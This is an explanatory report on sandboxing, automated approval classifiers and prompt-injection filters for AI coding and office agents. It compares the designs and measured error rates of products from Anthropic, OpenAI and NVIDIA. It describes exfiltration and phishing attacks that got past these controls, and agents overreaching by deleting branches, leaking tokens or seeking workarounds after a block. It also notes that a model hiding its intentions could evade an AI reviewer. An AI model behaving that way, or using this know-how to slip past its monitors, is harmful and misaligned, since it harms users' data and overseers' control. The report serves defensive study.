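A narrow sandbox rule often takes more work than a broad one. A user who wants to run a single Docker command can write a rule for that command alone or exempt Docker entirely. The broad rule is tempting because it also covers any Docker command the user needs later. Anthropic warns that if an exempted command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access.

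Existing permission rules can also let commands run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude Code may retry the command outside, normally with the user's approval. But a rule that lets the command run without a prompt also approves the retry. Many users have such a rule for an interpreter such as Python. If they turn on the sandbox and keep that rule, a blocked Python script could run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. A strict mode prevents these retries, but tasks that depend on them then fail.

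Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default. On Linux it needs extra packages, and it does not run directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. This lets people keep working, but it goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default, and a developer who doesn't notice the failure may believe the sandbox is running.

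An organisation can require the sandbox and stop it from failing open in this way. Claude Code then ignores settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox, so exceptions for approved tools have to come from administrators or individual developers. This protects against a hostile project, but it means more setup work for everyone else.

### NVIDIA's stricter advice

When Claude Code asks about a new site, the user can allow it for the rest of the session or permanently. OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for a session. NVIDIA opposes remembering approvals like these for actions that would otherwise break the sandbox's isolation. Its guidance gives the example of a terminal's startup file, whose commands run whenever the user opens a terminal. If the user approves a legitimate edit to that file and the product remembers the approval, an attacker could later use it to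 plant code there.

Asking for approval every time produces more prompts, which people may then read less carefully, as with Chrome's repeated SSL warnings. NVIDIA addresses this with a tight allowlist prepared in advance, so that routine work triggers no prompts and the remaining ones are rare. This shifts much of the work from the user to whoever writes and maintains the list.

The guidance also recommends putting the whole development environment inside the sandbox and blocking reads outside the project. Claude Code and Codex allow such reads by default. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs can run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says this sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

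Full separation usually means a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An ordinary sandbox shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the user's other programs, so a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker escape. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for this reason and argues that their overhead is often modest compared with the wait for the model. Haugland says Cursor rejected them on the Mac because of "unacceptable startup latency and memory overhead". Neither source gives measurements. A delay that is small compared with an hour of unattended work may still irritate someone waiting for a one-second command.

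OpenAI avoided virtual machines and containers for local work partly because many developers have customized their laptops over time, and reproducing such a setup elsewhere takes work. Anthropic rates setup effort as minimal for the built-in sandbox on a Mac, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine that the user provides.

After six months of assessing agents, the same NVIDIA team gave even stricter advice in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. The team recommends avoiding command-line tools wherever possible and denying network access by default. It explains that an allowlist of commands gives limited protection because even a permitted test or install command can run arbitrary code. Properly restricted network access slowed the team's attacks and made them less reliable.

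Most of the agents the team assessed were connected to chat systems. An office assistant may not need a command line, but a coding agent is much less useful if it can't run tests. For agents that need a command line, NVIDIA recommends permitting only a short list of commands, running them in an isolated environment and installing packages only from validated sources. In the bug-fixing task, the developer would have to wait if nobody had yet validated the package the fix required.

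### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic accepted the overhead of a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it wanted a boundary that did not depend on the user's judgement. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent could access only two folders on the computer, the one the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder, and passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine.

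Claude Code has a component outside the sandbox that decides whether each command must run inside it. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval could cause that component to exempt a command. The original Cowork had no such component, so neither the agent nor a tired user could exempt a command from the sandbox.

Users could still lose work inside the chosen folder, so Cowork offers three kinds of access: read only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last would prevent mistaken deletions, but the agent could still overwrite a good file with a bad one.

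With this design, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and the agent could not help find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop, the part that calls the model and chooses the next action, out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. The agent could then keep responding if the virtual machine crashed.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other software such as a database, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some had to run on the user's computer anyway because they worked with other programs on it. Anthropic now treats them like any other user-installed software and lets administrators decide which ones to permit.

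Anthropic describes the security effect of moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine as minimal, since the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. That is reasonable for code, but the virtual machine no longer confines everything the agent does. According to Anthropic's guide for administrators, the agent in the revised design also read and wrote files in connected folders and fetched web pages outside the virtual machine, under permission checks in the application. Those checks have to be right in every case. For example, a shortcut in a permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the application must work out where it leads before deciding whether to allow access.

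Companies had a different objection. Many install security software that watches each employee's computer for suspicious activity, but the virtual machine's isolation meant this software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. OpenAI's staff use Codex in their normal environment, and OpenAI combines alerts from its security software with Codex's logs to find out what the user and the agent were trying to do.

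Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explained that users also disliked the virtual machine's use of disk space and battery power and its effect on performance, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). By October 2026 Anthropic had a new version that runs a separate virtual machine in the cloud for each session. Anthropic now runs both the agent loop and code execution on its own servers by default, and the desktop application fetches files from the user's computer when the agent needs them.

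The move addresses the complaints about battery life and closed laptops, but it makes local work depend on a connection to Anthropic. In *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July that outside researchers had found a way for the local version of Cowork to leave its virtual machine and reach files on a Mac. Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

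### What a permitted destination allows

In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that Cowork could leak files without connecting to a forbidden site (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. That service was on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without it, so the network filter, which checked the destination, let the files through as designed.

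After the leak, Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry should be understood as granting a capability, because it permits every function that the agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of places that were safe to contact. If a site accepts uploads from anyone with an account, an agent allowed to contact it can also send data to strangers.

The same applies to the bug-fixing task, where the agent needs access to the company's code-hosting site to push the fix. An allowlist entry for that site doesn't distinguish the company's repository from an attacker's. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes a similar weakness in an NVIDIA product. Attacks on it succeeded without breaking any sandbox policy because they used access the agent needed for normal work, such as installing packages.

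A narrower permission has to specify the allowed action as well as the site. Anthropic changed Cowork's proxy to accept requests to the company's service only if they carry the current session's credential. This blocks requests that use the attacker's account. The web version of Claude Code restricts Git pushes in a similar way. Its sandbox holds only a limited credential, and Anthropic's proxy adds the real one after checking details such as whether the push goes to the permitted branch.

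Such checks take engineering work for every service, and a mistake in one can create a new vulnerability. Anthropic found that the widely used virtual machine and sandbox components had been dependable, while its own custom proxy failed. Narrower permissions need more custom software of this kind, so they don't automatically make the whole system safer.

In an internal phishing exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude Code what looked like routine instructions from a colleague. The instructions included a request to send login credentials to an outside address, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Defences that check whether the agent's actions conflict with the user's wishes had little to detect, because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on access to the credentials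 could have helped.

Claude Code's default sandbox would normally have shown a prompt before connecting to an unlisted address, but an employee who trusted the instructions might well have approved it. Keeping the credentials out of reach works whether or not the employee approves the connection. Claude Code can pass commands a placeholder instead of a password or key, and its proxy inserts the real value only in requests to sites the user has chosen. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of what to protect, so someone has to name each file and setting. On a Mac, the sandbox normally blocks a protected file completely, so tools that log in with it stop working inside the sandbox.

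## Auto mode, in which a model approves actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier decides which actions to approve. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to stop overreach and honest mistakes, because its own agents had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live database.

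### From tool call to decision

Most actions never reach the classifier. In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, each action in the bug-fixing task falls into one of three tiers:

1. Reading the bug report and searching the code can't change anything, so a built-in list of safe tools lets them run. The user's own allow rules also apply here, unless they are broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Claude Code sets aside a rule that allows any Python script, for example, for as long as auto mode is on.
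2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic reasons that the user can check them later through version control, and skipping the classifier avoids a delay on the most routine work.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The install, the test run and the push all belong here.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows run at once. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

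Both stages follow the same written rules. The classifier first compares an action with a list of things to block, such as sending company data to outside services or switching off logging. It then looks for an exception, and finally checks whether the user authorised the action. In the bug-fixing task, an exception covers the install if the project's dependency list already includes the package. No such exception covers a newly discovered package, so the classifier's decision depends on the user's request.

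The rules on authorisation are strict. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, and "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". However, Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code does not store such a limit as a rule, so the limit is lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation.

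Anthropic has since relaxed some rules and added many others. In March, the classifier blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. It now allows pushes to almost any branch of the repository the agent is working in, although it still checks their content. This reduces interruptions, but a repository without its own branch protection has one fewer safeguard against a bad fix.

### What the classifier reads

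In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's explanations and tool results, including the contents of files the agent had read.

It removed the explanations because an agent trying to finish a task may describe a risky step as safe or already approved by the user, which might mislead the classifier. It removed the tool results because they can contain an attacker's instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for this without seeing the file.

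Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on the company's set of overreach cases when the explanations and results were included. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

This protection deprives the classifier of information about where things came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. It also can't read a script that came with the project, because it sees only the script's name. It can judge a script the agent wrote during the session, because the text appears in a tool call.

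*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a common command for deleting the files a build leaves behind. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, it removes only the build output, and in the other it removes the source code and the repository's history. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

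Anthropic has since restored some of this information to the classifier. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work and sends the result to the classifier. The classifier's input now also includes whether a push would go to a public or private repository, and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. That file can come with a repository, so it may be less trustworthy than the other additions.

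### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases of overreach and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

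The second stage reduces wrong blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless calls. It reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it cannot reduce the number of misses and may increase it.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose there is one dangerous action for every 10,000 harmless calls, as in the invented example earlier. Over 100,000 harmless calls, the second stage would prevent 8,100 wrong blocks and let through about one more of the ten dangerous actions. Most developers would probably accept that, but a company whose agents can delete customer data might not.

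The 17% corresponds to 9 misses among only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, which suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs. The 52 cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused the action or because a later review flagged it. The set omits overreach that looked reasonable to everyone, which the classifier may be more likely to miss.

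In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

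### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to evade the block. The session continues, so the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block.

If every block ended the session instead, a 0.4% error rate would cut short about 33% of sessions with 100 harmless reviewed calls, assuming wrong blocks occur at random (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). With the first stage alone, almost no session of that length would finish.

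After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls at random, it would take about 5,000 such calls to reach twenty blocks. Wrong blocks probably come in clusters, however, since Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about a company's systems. An administrator can provide that information by listing the repositories and services the company trusts, which is similar to maintaining a sandbox's allowlist.

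The limits also matter for safety, because each retry is another chance for a dangerous action to be approved. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that tried three variations would get at least one approved about 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to give similar attempts the same result.

Unattended runs now have less of this protection. In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached either limit if there was no user to ask. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. More overnight tasks will finish as a result, but the limits no longer cap the number of attempts in these runs.

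Users can overrule many blocks if they are specific. For example, permission to force-push has no effect unless the user names the branch. Other blocks can't be lifted in conversation. Anthropic says users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves to send secrets or private code to an outside service. This protects against the careless approvals that made manual prompts weak, but it is somewhat inconvenient for users who have a good reason.

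### The August evidence on safety

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published the experiment in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, along with several other comparisons. One of these looked at flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

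However, users chose their own mode, and some may switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm and could have a higher rate of it, even if manual approval were safer for any given task.

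Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context about the repository. Apollo then tested again with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

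Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, and it suggests a real improvement. But Anthropic does not report how many more harmless actions the stronger classifier blocks, and a stricter classifier would catch more attacks even if it were no better at telling them apart from harmless actions.

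Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off and no classifier, attacks on the same models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers 720 attempts on each model. The classifier therefore had almost no successful attacks to block, so the result is mainly evidence about the models rather than the classifier.

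The attackers had also optimised their attacks against an older Claude model rather than auto mode, so an attacker who studies the classifier may do better. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher named Rehberger got attacks through auto mode in three or four out of five runs, though each version had only five runs. Willison suggested another route, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. Each command looks like a routine part of the job, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent such an attack.

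### Gains in output

The benefits are also hard to measure. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, because the first people to switch may have had more work to delegate or tasks that suit an agent. Pull requests can also be small, and Anthropic does not say how many of the extra ones were accepted.

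Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This makes new kinds of work possible. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Tasks like this suit auto mode because the agent can use a numerical score to check whether each change has helped.

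Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. Wrong blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless calls it reviews, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Whether the blocks were useful depends on what the classifier stopped. Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff, including an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an internal upload had failed.

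### From research preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Claude Code users on the Team plan, and Anthropic at first recommended using it only in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had chosen another mode. Anthropic also stopped charging those subscribers for the computing the classifier used. Enterprise customers and customers using Claude through cloud providers could still choose whether to turn it on.

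On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. All the figures it had published were for Claude Code and may not carry over to those apps, many of whose users do not program.

According to the current documentation, auto mode is the default on every plan and through every provider for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. Unattended runs also start in manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise, and in manual mode their actions fail if they need approval.

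The documentation no longer limits auto mode to isolated environments. It recommends auto mode where the user trusts "the general direction" of the task, but not as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations. If the server that reviews an action returns no decision, Claude Code refuses the action, whereas its sandbox fails open by default.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026, but it reviews only requests to go beyond the agent's sandbox or its limits on files and the network, such as the install and the push in the bug-fixing task. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* explains that a second agent answers these requests, while the sandbox and limits stay the same.

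*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's staff. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

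Much of this convenience comes from the sandbox, because 93% of the actions never go to the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer can't prevent harm within the permitted folders, such as an agent overwriting good code.

OpenAI's error rates look similar to Anthropic's, but the tests differ. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Some of its refusals may have been correct, since people approve requests so readily. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which may be easier or harder to catch than Anthropic's 52 real cases.

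Trębacz and colleagues report that auto mode caught 99.3% of prompt injection attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They explain that the model judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed.

Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Claude's results were better in both conditions, but the effect of the controls is clearer in Codex's because many attacks succeeded with full access. Anthropic paid for the comparison and notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. For both products, the testers used their own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards built into the companies' versions.

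Trębacz and colleagues do not claim that Auto-review guarantees security. Their testers misled it into approving commands. The researchers also warn that it would not reliably stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions, because the model could make its requests look harmless.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside the two companies have tested auto mode in at least three studies. They report many more dangerous actions getting through than Anthropic does, partly because they looked for different things.

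Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for work on software infrastructure. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open the exact target, the extent of the change or its risk. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, used 97 office tasks, such as updating a rent payment. For each, they proposed calls that the task did not need, such as a transfer to a stranger, and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. Wu, Chen and colleagues, who gave the `make clean` example, hid destructive code in tools that the user asked the agent to run. They paired each dangerous task with a matching task in which the tool was harmless.

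| Test | Dangerous or unneeded actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | 81.0% (70.3% of those the classifier reviewed) | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| Sharma and colleagues | 30.1%, weighted by harm | 1.3–2.5% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues, hidden damage | Harm in 62.7% of tasks | In 3.9% of harmless twins |

The classifier did worst on AmPermBench, where it allowed most of the actions it should have blocked and blocked nearly a third of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested the first release, before Anthropic strengthened it. Still, vague requests are common in real work, and the classifier is supposed to treat anything the user did not specify as unauthorised.

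The benchmark also revealed a problem with the second tier, edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the files that record a system's state instead, with much the same effect. On tasks that involved cleaning up old files, 92.9% of the dangerous actions were not blocked. Version control lets a user find and reverse such an edit, but only if nothing has acted on it first.

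Sharma and colleagues also show what auto mode gains by being permissive. Four research defences using the same deciding model allowed only 8% to 11% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, but refused 5% to 32% of the legitimate calls on which auto mode was also tested. Auto mode reduced task completion from 92.4% to 89.0%, while three of the four defences reduced it by 11 to 35 percentage points.

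The exception was Progent, which writes a list of permitted calls for each task and revises it as results arrive. It lost no completed tasks and allowed about 10% of the unneeded calls. On well-defined office tasks, a control can therefore be stricter than auto mode without causing the agent to complete fewer tasks. The calls needed for a coding task are harder to list in advance, so this may not hold for the work Claude Code mainly does. The measure is also somewhat unfair to auto mode, because Anthropic designed it to block dangerous actions, not actions that are merely unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by giving an irreversible payment 27 times the weight of a harmless read.

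Wu, Chen and colleagues found that hidden damage occurred in 71.6% of tasks with no approval step and 62.7% with auto mode. On another benchmark of 682 risky coding tasks, auto mode reduced the rate of harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. The researchers used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so these results reflect auto mode's design more than the product people use. The runs without approval also used a different agent program, which may explain part of the differences.

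A proposed system called Caper runs each command in a container with no network access before deciding whether to allow it. The system records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the system keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

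When Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper, using the same models, the share of tasks with hidden damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless counterparts of those tasks. On the other benchmark, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper added about half a second to each approved command and a second and a half to each blocked one, not counting the time the model took to decide.

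Caper did best on a benchmark that its developers built around the kind of harm it detects. A hostile script could also detect the container and delay its attack, which neither benchmark tested. Restoring the earlier state cannot undo anything the command has already sent over the network. Network access therefore has to be blocked while the command runs, or limited to approved sites, so someone still has to decide in advance which destinations to trust for installing a new package or pushing a fix.

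## Filters on what the agent reads

An input filter acts on hostile text before the agent's model reads it, while approval prompts, sandboxes and automated approvers respond only when the agent tries to act on that text. If the filter removes the attacker's instruction, nobody has to judge the action it would have caused.

### One email and four filters

Suppose a user tells an office agent to do what Bob asks in his latest email. Bob wants the agent to send the attached meeting summary to Alice and add the next meeting to the calendar for 26 May. Below his request, he has forwarded a supplier's newsletter in which an attacker has planted a sentence telling the agent to send every attachment to an outside address. The email is invented, but Bob's request closely follows an example from the agent tests in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

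| Filter | What the agent receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Block suspect texts | A notice in place of the email | Bob's request and the attachment |
| Delete instructions | The email without the planted sentence | Bob's request too, if the filter deletes every instruction |
| Pass on only the data needed | Alice's name, the date and the file | What Bob wants done with them |
| Add a warning | The whole email and a note that it may contain an attack | Nothing, but the planted sentence is still there |

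Blocking requires only a yes or no from a detector. Some detectors are small, fast models trained to recognise injections. Others use a large language model to classify the text, which takes an extra call and more time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences. Seventeen of the defences check a whole message, or everything the agent has read so far, as one unit. With these, the user loses an entire email because of one planted sentence. Only six of the 41 work on individual passages or words.

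Deleting only the planted instructions keeps more of the email. A tool called PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete them, and Li and colleagues consider this less damaging than blocking the email. But PromptArmor has to identify which of the email's three requests came from an attacker, which is harder than detecting that the email contains requests.

Passing on only the data works well if the user has already said what to do with it. To carry out "send the attached summary to the person Bob names", the agent needs only a name and a file, but to "do what Bob asks" it needs the request itself. Some designs apply this idea to the whole agent by keeping untrusted text away from the part that plans. The approach also assumes that the data is correct. If an attacker can change the recipient's address in the email, the agent will send the summary to the wrong person without reading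 any hostile instructions.

A warning is the least burdensome filter, and Claude Code adds one when a probe flags a tool result as suspect. It only helps if the model acts on it. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 576 attacks on banking tasks against small open models. One of the models, Qwen-3-14B, carried out the attacker's action in 81.9% of cases with no defence. The rate rose to 86.3% with a warning in the prompt, 88.7% when the software marked untrusted text as untrusted, and 86.5% with a keyword filter. Zhu and colleagues think the additions may distract the model.

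Marking untrusted text seems to work better with more capable models. In tests by Li and colleagues, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 27.6% for GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

### Instructions the agent has to follow

Bob's request and the attacker's are both instructions that arrived by email, and the user wrote neither of them. A filter that removes all instructions from incoming text protects the agent from the attacker but also removes Bob's request, so the agent can't carry it out.

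Coding agents have the same problem. In one AgentDyn scenario, the agent's push fails because a colleague has changed the shared repository, and the error message contains instructions to download the newer version first or force an overwrite. Without the message, the agent would know only that the push failed, but following the suggestion to overwrite, which comes from a legitimate source, could destroy the colleague's work.

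Li and colleagues argue that most instructions in outside content are harmless and useful, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. They add that whether an instruction can be trusted depends on where it appears. A request to log in is normal on an official part of a shop's page but suspicious in a customer review. A detector that receives only the text can't take its location into account.

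Wang and colleagues reviewed the designs of the 41 defences and judged that 34 could not handle a task in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Earlier tests did little to expose this problem. AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests, has 97 user tasks, and Li and colleagues counted only six that require the agent to change its plan along the way. The material the agent reads in these tests also contains few helpful instructions, so a defence that makes the agent ignore all instructions in it can still score well on both protection and task completion.

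### Protection, completion and delay

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI to measure how existing defences affect such tasks. Depending on the kind of task, the agent copies a detail it has read (such as an account number) into its next action, follows an if-then condition, finds a minimum or maximum, uses a tool the user has named, or follows instructions in a document because the user told it to. Each kind of task has a matching attack.

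The researchers tested eight defences on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. They measured attack success, task completion without attacks, time, and the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). The table gives time and input tokens as a share of the undefended agent's.

| Defence | What it does | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 105% | 107% |
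| Delimiters | Marks where untrusted text begins and ends | 94% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the text | 97% | 101% |
| Instruction | Adds a defensive instruction | 95% | 103% |
| Tool Filter | Allows only tools that seem relevant at the start | 84% | 77% |
| Task Shield | Checks whether each action serves the user's request | 311% | 178% |
| Melon | Reruns the agent with the user's request hidden | 192% | 213% |
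| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 79% | 104% |

The first four defences added little or no time. Wang and colleagues report that with defences of this kind, such as delimiters and paraphrasing, the agent also completed about as many tasks as it did undefended, but the protection was negligible.

Melon and Progent protected better against some attacks, almost eliminating those that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool or abused the user's permission to follow a document. Melon works on the principle that if the agent makes the same tool call without knowing the user's request, the call probably came from the content it read. However, Melon nearly doubled the running time, and Progent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. Progent's apparent speed is misleading because it often refused early and so did less work.

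Neither did much against attacks that altered an account number, a condition or a calculation. The resulting payment uses a permitted tool and looks normal, so checking the tool doesn't catch it. A filter that looks for instructions would probably miss an altered account number too.

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the tested defences combined high trustworthiness, high task completion and low delay. In their explanation, people can write reliable rules or approve actions but are slow. Isolating the agent from untrusted content is secure and fast but prevents some legitimate work. Letting a model decide is flexible and fairly quick, but nobody can guarantee that the model decides correctly.

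The explanation is plausible, but testing eight defences on one small model from 2024 can't show that the conflict is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues define trustworthiness as security plus the ability to explain a decision, and the experiment measured only security. It also included no filter that detects and removes suspect text, so its results are more relevant to warnings, rewording and checks on actions.

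How much a defence hinders an agent also depends heavily on the tasks, since Progent did not reduce the number of tasks completed on the well-defined office tasks that Sharma and colleagues used.

### Over-blocking in the SIEVE tests

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is meant to reduce both blocked work and delay by checking closely only when necessary. The system checks the agent's actions and leaves the text it reads unchanged. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls and notes where each detail should come from. Ordinary code compares every proposed action with the graph and immediately allows those that match. The rest go to a second model, which can approve them, block them or ask the user.

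One study compared SIEVE with three other defences on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent must work out the right action from what it reads. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro and faced 320 attacks. A clean task is one without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per clean task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% | not given |
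| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 42.5% | 27.2% | 21,209 |
| DRIFT | 6.56% | 82.5% | 40.9% | 29,945 |
| ARGUS | 9.69% | 90.0% | 39.1% | 21,545 |
| SIEVE | 5.94% | 97.5% | 43.8% | 17,837 |

IPIGuard has the lowest attack success rate. It plans the tool calls in advance and holds the agent to that plan, so it also blocks legitimate steps that the agent discovers later. Of 320 attacks, 9 succeeded against IPIGuard and 19 against SIEVE, but IPIGuard completed 55 fewer of every 100 clean tasks. Few users would accept that tradeoff unless attacks were common or extremely damaging. Wasted runs also raise IPIGuard's token use to 49,903 per completed task, compared with 18,294 for SIEVE.

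Liang and colleagues tested their own system and chose its thresholds, so SIEVE's lead needs independent confirmation. The completion rates are also consistent with a set of only 40 clean tasks. If so, SIEVE completed three more tasks than ARGUS, which could be chance, and 22 more than IPIGuard, which is much less likely to be. A model also answered SIEVE's questions in place of a user. In real use those questions would be approval prompts, and the table doesn't include the effort of answering them.

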